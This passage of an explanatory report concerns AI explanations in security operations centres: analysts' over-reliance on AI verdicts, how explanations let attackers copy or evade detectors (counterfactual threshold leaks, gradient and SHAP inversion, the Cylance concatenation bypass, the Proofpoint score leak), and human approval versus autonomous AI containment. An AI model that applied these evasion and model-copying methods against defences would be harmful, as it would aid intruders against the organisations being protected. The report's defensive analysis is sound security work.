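Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the disappointing results come partly from the tasks researchers chose. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. When participants had to answer a question about a passage, for instance, reading the AI's reasoning took roughly as long as answering the question themselves. Accepting the AI's answer saves effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think people choose whether to do so by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

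Five studies with 731 participants tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, which matched the results of earlier experiments. They did reduce it in hard mazes, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to understand or paid participants more for correct answers.

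The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this account. Its 2,784 participants labelled data using AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

For the finance employee's login, a rationale such as "this pattern suggests a stolen password" is hard to check, because the analyst must do most of the investigation to find out whether it is true. The log entry for the newly registered phone takes a minute to open, and a call to the employee may settle the case. Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning implies that the log entry should reduce over-reliance, but the rationale may not.

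Other experiments suggest that sources help in this way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Participants also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A system that edits its explanations to make them consistent may therefore remove a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

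*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) is closer to log analysis, since its chatbot makes claims about sequences of events. Citations let the reader open the steps and results behind each claim. Participants judged wrong claims less accurate with citations than with program code or no explanation. They judged correct claims more accurate with citations than with no explanation. The study measured only how accurate the claims seemed to participants, who did not act on them.

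*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Checking the evidence may make people more sceptical, but people who already distrust a system also have more reason to check.

A maze shows everything needed to check a route, but in a SOC the agent's evidence trail includes only what the agent looked up. An analyst can therefore confirm every item in the trail and still approve the wrong verdict.

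### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can also make people think before they agree with an AI's suggestion, using measures psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on 199 people, who were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

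Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made participants less willing to follow correct suggestions.

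Other attempts to make users think have had the same side effect. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with a "devil's advocate" that argues against the user's choice. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while the recommender did the reverse. An AI that only analysed the case reduced both when the system's accuracy was low. This gives some support to ContextBuddy's design, which offers evidence without a verdict.

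Analysts who must judge every alert before seeing the AI's verdict lose most of the time that automation was supposed to save. A SOC could instead hide the verdict until the analyst has judged the alert only for a small random sample, or for alerts where a mistake would be especially harmful. The random sample would also show how analysts perform without help. Planting a few known errors, as Bono did, would show how many analysts catch when they have the AI's help. A SOC that tracks only how often its analysts agree with the AI cannot distinguish good judgement from automation bias.

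### Uncertainty and the cost of a miss

A system that displays its uncertainty could direct the analyst's attention to the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but only if its uncertainty is higher for those verdicts. The evidence for a benefit is weak. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing measures outperformed two simple designs, one of which included a confidence figure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test in which 400 people used a language model with disclaimers, highlighted uncertainty or less direct answers. These measures reduced over-reliance in some cases but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In Tariq and colleagues' study, participants sometimes ignored advice that was correct but cautiously worded.

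Part of the difficulty is that a probability does not tell an analyst what to do. She also needs to know how the cost of missing an attack compares with the cost of a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building these costs into the display. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative, *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Passing it on for investigation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, *C*<sub>FP</sub>. The two are equal when *p* reaches this threshold:

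$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should pass on any alert whose probability of being an attack is at least 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%, even though most alerts near that threshold will be harmless. An explanation that lowers her estimate from 30% to 15% may make the alert look innocent, but she should still pass it on.

The probability has to be correct for the SOC's own queue. For the Tallinn detector, a score of 0.90 could correspond to a probability of only about 8% in a live queue. That is just below the threshold, so the rule would close the alert. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 1/21, or about 5%, and the same alert would go to an investigator.

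Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the rule to a public dataset of network attacks, counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. For one of their two detectors, a random forest, they calibrated the probabilities and lowered the threshold from the usual 0.50 to 1/11. This cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. The weighted total of errors fell by more than 90%.

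Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts with fixed rules instead of testing real ones. One simulated analyst, described as "over-trusting", passes on an alert only if its raw score is at least 0.70. This analyst misses more attacks than one who follows the cost-based rule, but that result follows from the thresholds the researchers chose. Their display also labels probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain and sends those alerts for investigation as a precaution. The threshold of 1/11 already sends them, so the label had no effect on the results. The researchers plan a study with 40 participants, which could show whether people follow the recommended threshold when they see it.

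## What explanations tell an attacker, and whether secrecy is the answer

Knowing a detector's threshold and the signs behind its score helps an analyst judge an alert, but it also lets an attacker plan a theft that raises no alert. However, recent measurements suggest that some common explanations add little to what an attacker can learn by testing a model. An operator therefore gains more from controlling who receives each explanation, and from detecting behaviour that attackers can't easily change, than from withholding explanations from analysts.

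### What an explanation discloses

A thief who saw the SHAP values for the finance login, 0.45 for the address and 0.40 for the transfer, would learn which signs to change but not how small a transfer has to be to pass. A counterfactual can reveal that limit, because it describes the nearest case that the detector would have let through, such as "no alert for a transfer under 8 gigabytes".

Without the counterfactual, the thief could still look for the limit by trial and error. Suppose the limit lies between 0 and 40 gigabytes, and the thief can see whether an attempt raises an alert. If each attempt halves the remaining range, eight attempts narrow it to less than 0.2 gigabytes (40 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.16). But some of those attempts raise alerts, which an analyst may investigate. The counterfactual gives the thief the limit at once, with no failed attempts.

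*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, researchers used counterfactuals to rebuild decision trees and random forests exactly. Another found that several varied counterfactuals disclosed more than a single one. Wachter and colleagues had suggested giving people several because they are more useful to the reader than one.

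Some explanations of neural networks report the gradient, which is how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. A linear model shows why this can disclose so much. Its score is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and its gradient is *w*, the complete list of weights. One explanation gives an attacker all the weights, and one score then gives the constant *b*. A large neural network has no single list of weights like this, so an attacker needs many more explanations to copy it.

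An AI agent's trail of lookups reveals less about the detector and more about the investigation. A thief who read the trail for the finance login would learn that the SOC had found the newly registered phone and that the agent had not examined the employee's laptop.

Explanations can also disclose personal data. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

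where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value in this case and *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average value. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work backwards. If each gigabyte adds 0.01 to the score, the average transfer is 2 gigabytes and the SHAP value is 0.38, the employee sent 2 + 0.38 ÷ 0.01 = 40 gigabytes. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that proved exact recovery of this kind for linear regression, and another that partly reconstructed people's data from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A SOC that deletes its logs but keeps the explanations may therefore still hold some of the data.

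An attacker may also try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a detector trained on a company's own incidents, this could reveal which malware the company has encountered. The evidence that such attacks work is mixed. In one test on credit data, counterfactuals let an attacker identify about 5% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that were not in the training data. Several other combinations of data and method gave results close to guessing.

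### Who can read it

Nadeem and colleagues point out that analysts and attackers use explanations in similar ways for opposite purposes. They criticise security papers that offer explanations to analysts and developers while also exposing those explanations to attackers.

The security operations centre (SOC) needs the fullest explanations, including the rule, threshold and exceptions behind each automated action. These are also the details an attacker would most like to know.

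The vendor needs to know which features caused errors, preferably across many customers. But attackers target vendors too. *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025) lists break-ins at several vendors, including two at Kaspersky, and describes a report by the security company SentinelOne about the criminals and states that try to get into its systems.

The blocked employee needs to know that the defence disabled the account, broadly why, and whom to call. A message on the login screen may reach the thief instead, so it should not mention the 8-gigabyte limit. The SOC can give more detail by phone after checking who is calling. Whether the law entitles the employee to more than this is a separate question.

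An intruder who is already inside the network may be able to read whatever the analysts read. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, last revised July 2025), a joint advisory from seven agencies in four countries, describes a criminal group that often searches a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its own intrusion. Its members also frequently join the calls where staff plan their response, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them. The advisory covers conversations between people, but the group could also read an AI explanation that an analyst pasted into the same chat channel.

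Some intruders get as far as the security product's own console. SecurityWeek quotes SentinelOne's warning that console access lets an attacker disable protections, change settings or suppress detections. Hiding the explanations from such an intruder achieves little, because they can switch off an alert without knowing what triggered it.

### How much explanations add

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons, such as a better way of choosing what to test. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define what an explanation adds as the difference between two otherwise identical attackers:

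$$\Delta = M(o, e, K, Q) - M(o, K, Q)$$

*M* is the attacker's success, *o* is the model's ordinary output, *e* is the explanation, *K* is what the attacker already knows, and *Q* is the number of queries allowed. They note that many studies change several of these at once, so a high success rate with explanations is weak evidence about Δ.

The comparisons below come closer to isolating it. Most concern copying a model, which gives an attacker a private place to practise, where failed attempts raise no alerts. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the copy gives the same answer as the original.

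| Explanation available | Attacker's task | Without it | With it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Copy a model that reads handwritten digits, to 95% accuracy | 1,000 queries | 10 queries | Oksuz and colleagues |
| Gradients | Copy a larger image model, to 81% accuracy | 20 million queries | 2.5 million queries | Oksuz and colleagues |
| Counterfactuals | Identify training records in brain-wave data | 58% accuracy | 77% accuracy | Oksuz and colleagues |
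| SHAP ranking of inputs | Copy models of tabular data | Baseline | 0.2 points lower | Magara and colleagues |
| LIME ranking of inputs | Copy models of tabular data | Baseline | 0.6 points lower | Magara and colleagues |
| LIME value ranges | Copy models of tabular data | Baseline | 6.7 points higher | Magara and colleagues |

Magara and colleagues analysed a published attack that uses LIME or SHAP to decide which inputs to vary next, testing it on six public datasets and five types of model. Picking inputs by their SHAP or LIME ranking worked no better on average than picking them at random, although it did better against some models and worse against others.

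LIME's value ranges did help attackers. LIME can sort a number, such as the size of a transfer, into ranges and report which one a case falls into. Attackers who used the edges of those ranges to choose their next queries made better copies of the model, by as much as 41 percentage points. But the edges have little to do with the model. By default they are quartiles, the values that divide the explainer's background data into four equal parts, and attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well. The service's edges had a clear advantage, of about five points, only when the attacker's data lacked most of the categories that the model could predict.

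The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. Against a logistic regression model of crop data, the original attack produced a copy that agreed with the model 39.5% of the time when the service withheld the ranges and 80.4% when it supplied them. The new attack reached 91.6%. This was one of its best results, but on datasets containing only categorical data it did slightly worse than the explanation-guided attack.

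None of the study's six datasets concerns security. The attackers also saw the model's probabilities and knew what type of model it was, whereas an outsider testing a SOC's detector may learn only whether it reacted. An explanation could therefore help that outsider more. The study did not test gradients or counterfactuals, and Oksuz and colleagues report that in a security setting, counterfactuals led to better copies of the model than predictions alone. The results therefore support giving out feature rankings more freely than counterfactuals.

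How much an attacker gains from needing fewer queries depends on how risky each query is. Against a live SOC, an attacker who needs 10 attempts instead of 1,000 could escape an analyst's notice. A criminal with a private copy of the product can make all 1,000 without any risk. Uren describes an underground market where criminals buy and rent access to security products, including test systems that block the product from reporting malware to its vendor. According to SecurityWeek, some groups pose as real companies to obtain licences, and others offer insiders more than $20,000.

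Attackers can also produce explanations themselves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, assumed an attacker who knew everything about one malware detector but had no inside knowledge of the detectors under attack. They used the explanation method SHAP on the known detector to decide how to alter malicious Android apps without changing what the apps do. The detection rates of four machine-learning detectors fell by 91.75% on average. How well an altered app evaded another detector depended on whether that detector relied on the same features as the known one.

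The altered apps also got past an average of 37 of 60 antivirus engines, but this figure overstates the effect of the alterations, since 28 of 67 engines had missed the unaltered malware in the paper's worked example. The results are five years old and don't show how current products would perform. The attack did not require any vendor to release an explanation, so withholding explanations would not have prevented it.

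### Two products that exposed their own scores

Two cases from 2019 show how much a real product's ordinary outputs can reveal, even without explanations in the modern sense. One product kept detailed logs, and the other attached a score to each email.

The antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Researchers at Skylight Cyber had access to the product, and its detailed logs exposed how it scored files, according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*. They found that the model gave too much weight to particular details of a file. They could get the product to accept known malware by adding harmless-looking content to it.

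Researchers reported bypassing Cylance's antivirus product with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The vendor's own tests found a success rate of 50%. CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed the description of the method as a universal bypass, saying that it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances.

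Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July, and the vendor had a fix for its cloud service three days later. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers not to rely on it alone. The logs had helped the researchers find a weakness in the model itself. Removing only the logs would have left that weakness in place and made it harder to find, for honest researchers as well as criminals.

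In the other case, Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into the hidden header of each message. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, says that an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and use it to write malicious emails that score well. The scores could reach outsiders when a customer's mail system returned a message sent to a nonexistent address.

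Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10. The company says the published score was an intermediate value that did not decide by itself whether to block an email, that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also use a newer filter that adapts to each recipient. As the vendor, Proofpoint had an interest in a low rating, but frequent updates do make a copied model go out of date.

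Proofpoint mainly recommended rejecting messages to non-existent addresses, which keeps the scores inside the organisation without hiding them from its staff. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Proofpoint says that this does not make the filter less effective, but customers had mostly used the header to see scoring results in their other systems, so removing it would take that information away from them as well as from the attacker.

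### Whether a detector should survive disclosure

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Security engineers have since applied his principle widely, holding that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. If the principle covered detectors, an operator could publish every explanation without harm.

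A modern cipher stays secure even when people know how it works, because they still cannot read a message without the key, which is random and unrelated to the message. This does not carry over completely to detectors, which have no key. A detector separates attacks from ordinary activity by features that attackers partly control, so an attacker who knows those features and the detector's limits knows how to stay within the limits. Some thefts also look exactly like ordinary work, so no detector can offer the kind of guarantee that a good cipher does.

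Kerckhoffs's reasons for distrusting secrecy still apply, though. A secret that many people share is likely to leak, and a commercial detector runs at thousands of organisations, with access that criminals can rent. A secret design is also slow and expensive to replace, whereas the owner of a leaked key can issue a new one and keep the system. In 2011, as Uren recounts, attackers stole the secret values behind RSA's login tokens, and investigators linked the theft to breaches at three defence contractors. New tokens could restore security without a new design.

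An operator can apply the principle in a weaker form by assuming that a capable attacker will eventually learn how the detector works. Secrecy then delays the attacker, and the operator decides how much effort that delay is worth. Settings that the operator can easily change, such as a threshold for each department, partly serve as a key.

Random checks come closer still, because an attacker can know the rule without knowing the outcome. Suppose an AI agent closes alerts by itself, and analysts review a random share *r* of the closed ones. If an intrusion produces *n* closed alerts, the chance that an analyst sees at least one of them is

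$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If the SOC reviews a random 5% of alerts, an intruder who raises 20 alerts has about a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed. The SOC could publish this calculation without weakening its defence. The method fails against an intruder who raises no alerts, and an analyst who reviews an alert may still misjudge it.

### Detection rules that anyone can read

Security teams have long published detection rules that attackers can also download. Suricata, which produced the alerts in the Tallinn study, can run free public rule sets, and the Sigma project publishes thousands of rules for searching logs. Some vendors also publish the rules their products use. Defenders keep using public rules because many attackers do not check them or cannot easily change their methods, and because outsiders can report mistakes in the rules.

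In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco suggested why some signs of an attack stay useful for longer than others. His "pyramid of pain" ranks them by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise them. A file's digital fingerprint is at the bottom because it changes if the attacker alters a single byte. It is followed by internet addresses, domain names, traces left on networks and machines, and the attacker's tools. The attacker's habits and techniques are at the top because they take time to relearn.

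Bianco was writing about detection, but his ranking also suggests how much harm a disclosure does. If the finance thief learns that the unfamiliar address raised suspicion, he may easily switch to another. Sending the files in smaller batches takes longer, which gives the SOC more time to notice. It is harder still to avoid registering a new phone, because the thief then needs another way past the login approval. An explanation that reveals the phone as the main evidence therefore helps the thief less than one that reveals the address.

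The Cylance weakness was near the bottom of the pyramid because an attacker could exploit it by adding content to a file, without rewriting the malware. The detectors that had learned fragments of certificates or quirks of a recording format have the same problem. Operators of such detectors can learn the most from an explanation, but they are also at the most risk if an attacker sees it.

CISA's advisory on Scattered Spider publicly discloses behaviour that defenders should look for. It reports that the group registers its own login-approval devices after taking over an account, the same behaviour that exposed the invented finance thief. The agencies evidently decided that warning thousands of potential victims was worth alerting the group. The advisory also shows the limits of Bianco's idea, because it says the group often changes its techniques to avoid detection, although some have stayed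 the same.

### Using explanations to harden a detector

*Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) calls explainability in security a "double-edged sword". Defenders should usually learn more than attackers from the same explanation methods, because they have the model, its training data and unlimited free queries. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defenders have missed.

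Sun and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies use the measure that guided the attack to improve their products. It combines how strongly a feature can move the score with how many malicious samples it affects, so developers can use it to find features that a detector relies on too heavily. The researchers also trained detectors without the most important features to test how well the measure identified them. If a removed feature was real evidence, however, the detector may miss attacks by people who never tried to evade it.

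Explanations can also show developers why a test attack succeeded. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) altered malware samples and images until models misclassified them, then compared the changes with explanations of the wrong answers. For an average model, 45% of the successful samples had only a weak link between the changes and the features the explanation identified as important. About 36% of the individual changes had pushed the model towards the correct answer.

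A developer who knew only that an attack had succeeded might therefore repair the wrong feature. But the weak links may also come from explanations that describe the model inaccurately, as those from LIME and SHAP sometimes do. A developer can check by repairing the suspected feature and running the attack again.

Few researchers have studied how attackers can use explanations. Of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed in 2022, 58% aimed to help people who use a model, and about 22% those who build it.

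### What restrictions cost the operator

Operators can limit who sees an explanation, how precise it is and when it appears. Each limit makes some attacks harder but also makes the explanation less useful to the people who run the defence.

| Restriction | Attack it makes harder | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Theft of stored explanations, curious insiders | Analysts may have to ask for details during an incident |
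| Coarser explanations | Locating a threshold | Harder to judge borderline alerts or check the settings |
| Delayed explanations | Adjusting an attack while it is under way | Blocked employees wait longer, and mistakes last longer |
| Added noise | Copying a model, identifying training data | Less faithful and less stable explanations |
| Limits on queries | Repeated testing | Legitimate users can reach the limit too |

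Restricting access by role probably takes the least away from defenders, because different roles need different explanations anyway. Tier 1 analysts, for example, make little use of feature weights, so these could be hidden from them, while investigators and the people who maintain the model keep full access. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with encryption, limits on how long they are kept, and a log of who has read them. None of this stops an intruder who has taken over an investigator's account. During a serious incident, the SOC may need a communication channel that does not depend on the company's accounts, and it should check who has joined each call.

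Coarser explanations protect a threshold only if the attacker cannot work it out another way. "An unusually large transfer" hides the 8-gigabyte limit from someone who only reads the explanation, but someone who can test the detector may still find the limit. Withholding LIME's ranges would have achieved little against Magara and colleagues, who could calculate their own. The coarse wording also prevents the analyst from telling whether the transfer was just over the limit or five times as large. An operator can avoid this by giving the SOC the exact figure and everyone else the coarse version.

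Delaying an explanation helps most while an intruder is still active. If the SOC withholds its reasons from the finance employee for a day, a thief who controls the account learns nothing useful that day. But an innocent employee can't challenge a mistake without knowing what it was. Checking the employee's identity by phone can deal with both problems, although Scattered Spider has also taken over victims' phone numbers and impersonated employees to help desks. Delaying the explanations given to analysts would defeat their purpose.

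Adding noise to explanations has worked much better against some attacks than others. Oksuz and colleagues report one study in which blurring or hiding parts of the explanations reduced training-data leakage by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another, a simple disturbance of the explanations changed the accuracy of a copied model by no more than 0.65 percentage points. A vendor that advertises protected explanations should therefore say which attack it tested them against.

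Adding noise to explanations makes them less faithful for analysts. Suppose the software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each SHAP value for the finance login. The true values are 0.45 for the address and 0.40 for the transfer, so the transfer would wrongly appear more important in about 36% of explanations. An attacker who can request the same explanation repeatedly can average the noise away, since averaging 100 copies cuts its standard deviation to a tenth. The software can prevent this by always returning the same noisy answer for the same alert, but then the analyst cannot tell when the ranking is wrong.

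Protecting one output can also leave another exposed. Oksuz and colleagues cite a defence that alters a model's confidence scores to hide which records were in its training data. Attackers who used the explanations instead still scored about 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Query limits slow down an attacker who needs thousands of answers. They are less effective against one who receives counterfactuals, because a few requests can disclose a lot and look like normal use, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. A simpler option for a SOC, though not for the operator of a public service, is to give outsiders no automatic counterfactuals and have a member of staff answer the few people who ask why the defence blocked them.

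## When the defence acts before a person can check it

An explanation gives an operator control only if it arrives while she can still act, and during a theft she may have only minutes. In the invented finance case, the account copies 40 gigabytes in an hour, or two-thirds of a gigabyte a minute. Suppose the detector raises its alert when the transfer passes 8 gigabytes, 12 minutes after the copying began. If the defence disables the account at once, a thief gets little more than 8 gigabytes. If it waits 15 minutes for an analyst, he gets 18, and if it waits 48 minutes, he gets all 40.

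### Approval, veto and review

Operators can involve a person before, during or after an automated response. Under approval, the system proposes an action and waits for someone to accept it. Under a veto, it announces the action and carries it out after a countdown unless someone objects. Under review, it acts immediately and someone examines the action later.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Files a thief gets | What an explanation can do |
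|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after 15 minutes | The account stays open | 18 GB | Help the analyst decide whether to act |
| Veto with a two-minute countdown | The system disables the account | 9.3 GB | Give the analyst a reason to stop the action, if she reads it in time |
| Review, with action after 21 seconds | The account stays disabled | 8.2 GB | Help an innocent employee get back in, and help developers correct the system |

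When a defence acts at the end of a countdown unless an analyst vetoes it, the veto works only if someone is watching. If no veto comes at two in the morning, the analyst may have agreed with the action or been busy with another alert, and the log looks the same in both cases. An analyst with two minutes to read needs to see the strongest reason against the action first. If the alert is about a login from abroad, for example, that could be a calendar showing that the employee is travelling. Most explanations instead list the reasons for the verdict.

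Review gives the operator control only over actions that she can reverse, such as disabling an account.

A simple comparison shows when approval is worth the delay. Let *p* be the probability that the system is responding to a real attack, *D* the damage that a real attack does during the wait, *H* the harm of a mistaken action, and *q* the share of mistaken actions that the approver rejects. Waiting is worthwhile when

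$$(1-p)\,q\,H > p\,D$$

Microsoft's stated precision for automatic containment gives *p* = 0.99. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with the agent's help rejected 46% of its wrong "malicious" verdicts, so this comparison uses *q* = 0.46. Approval is then worthwhile only if a mistaken action is more than 215 times as harmful as the delay. An explanation that helped the approver reject 90% of mistakes would lower that figure to 110. If the system were right only 90% of the time and *q* were still 0.46, the figure would be about 20. The comparison leaves out the analyst's time and the real attacks she wrongly lets continue, both of which count against approval.

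By this reasoning, a precise system should usually disable an ordinary account without waiting for human approval. An industrial controller is different, because isolating it by mistake can do hundreds of times more harm than an intruder does in 15 minutes.

### The argument for machine speed

The 21-second and two-minute delays come from Blackpoint Cyber's agent, which protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. *Blackpoint launches AI tool to halt identity attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the company's figures for containment as under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at the fastest. The agent can suspend an account, force a password reset and end active sessions, and it records its reasoning. It acts alone only when its confidence is high, and passes other cases to an analyst with the reasoning attached. People therefore see the reasoning before the action only when the agent's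 confidence is not high, so they see the reasoning behind a confident mistake only afterwards.

Blackpoint introduced this autonomy in stages, as its chief executive, Gagan Singh, describes in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026). For months the AI only recommended actions, and analysts asked whether they would have done exactly the same. This is a sensible way to gather evidence before removing approval, although an AI that agrees with analysts also repeats their mistakes. Neither article gives the share of containments that affected innocent users. Singh says the only measure that ultimately mattered to him was time to containment, but a system could improve on that measure while locking out more innocent users.

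Singh argues that defenders will need AI to fight AI, and other vendors agree. Mark McClain, the CEO of SailPoint, which sells identity security, says that the speed of autonomous attackers calls for a "completely different calculus" (Alspach, 2026, *SailPoint CEO Mark McClain*). Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* makes a similar case for "governed, agentic defense" and presents a design built on Microsoft's own products. Yagub Rahimov, an AI security expert, thinks human-led defences may struggle to keep up with coordinated groups of AI agents, but sees no need to panic (quoted in Sinkewicz, 2026, *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*).

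Vendors profit from this argument, but the arithmetic of the finance theft is the same whoever presents it. CISA, which sells no products, has also called for faster containment. The argument is strongest for actions that can be reversed quickly, and it does not show that every response must be automatic.

Lagonsin notes that many security teams remain cautious about handing over live containment without strict controls. Some practitioners also fear that skipped reviews will gradually give a model authority that nobody agreed to. Researchers who build these systems often want a person to make the final decision on the most disruptive actions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents its triage system as support for analysts and recommends human review of high-impact decisions. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial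 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives a human supervisor final authority over such actions.

Blackpoint's agent refers a case to a person when its confidence is low, whereas the researchers want a person to decide when the possible harm is high. A system that is 99% confident it should isolate a factory controller would go ahead under Blackpoint's rule but wait for a person under the researchers' rule. Comparing *H* and *D* favours waiting if the factory would lose enough from the isolation.

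### Explaining a defender that learned from rewards

Some researchers train defenders by reinforcement learning. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulated network, and receives rewards for stopping attacks and penalties for disrupting work. It gradually learns a value for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which is the total reward it expects to follow:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

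*r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Once trained, the defender normally takes the action with the highest value. Its choice depends on an estimate of what will happen next, which makes it harder to explain than a detector's label.

Feature attribution can show which inputs raised the value of disabling the account, but not what the defender expected to gain by it. A surrogate tree can summarise which action the defender takes in which situation, with the same risk of misdescribing it as a surrogate for a detector. Reward decomposition comes closer to a reason, because developers train the defender to keep a separate value for each kind of reward. With invented values for the finance case:

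| Action | Theft prevented | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| Collect more evidence first | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The analyst can see that the defender expects the extra protection to outweigh the disruption, and she can challenge that judgement. If she knows the employee has an urgent deadline, she might score the disruption at −5, which makes collecting evidence the better choice. Software can also simulate both actions and show the expected results side by side. Either explanation can be faithful to the defender's expectations and still mislead her, because a defender trained in an unrealistic simulation will have learned the wrong ones.

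### An explanation that helps decide whether to act

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed C-MADF, a system in which a score for the explanation helps determine whether the defence acts alone. The software learns from old logs which events cause which others, and uses those links to map the permitted steps. The system cannot, for example, go from a first alert to containment without collecting evidence. Two policies trained by reinforcement learning then choose among 18 actions. The "blue" policy earns rewards for stopping threats, and the "red" policy earns them for opposing disruption that the evidence does not justify.

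The system then calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS):

$$\text{ETS} = w_1\,\text{Clarity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Confidence}$$

The three weights add up to one, and each part lies between zero and one.

- **Clarity** rises when the explanation concentrates on a few inputs, when a linear formula fits the policy well near this case, and when small changes to the inputs leave the ranking of actions unchanged.
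- **Completeness** rises when the system met many similar situations in training, when it took varied actions in them, and when the explanation draws on varied inputs.
- **Confidence** rises when one action is clearly ahead, when its estimated value is stable, and when the two policies agree.

The system may act alone if the score is high, and collects more evidence if the score is middling. If the score is low or the policies disagree strongly, a person decides, using competing hypotheses, evidence, counterfactuals and a risk assessment.

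An explanation can score highly even if it rests on irrelevant evidence. One part of the clarity measure is 1 − *H*(*α*)/log *d*, where *H*(*α*) measures how widely the explanation spreads its weight over *d* inputs. With 256 inputs, an explanation that relies on a single input scores 1, the maximum, and one that relies equally on two scores 0.875. If a detector had learned one quirk of its training data, its explanations could therefore score very well on this part.

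Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public set of recorded laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices, some of them under attack. They compared it with three earlier detectors and with versions of C-MADF that each lacked one component.

| System | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three earlier detectors | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
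| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the red policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the blue policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

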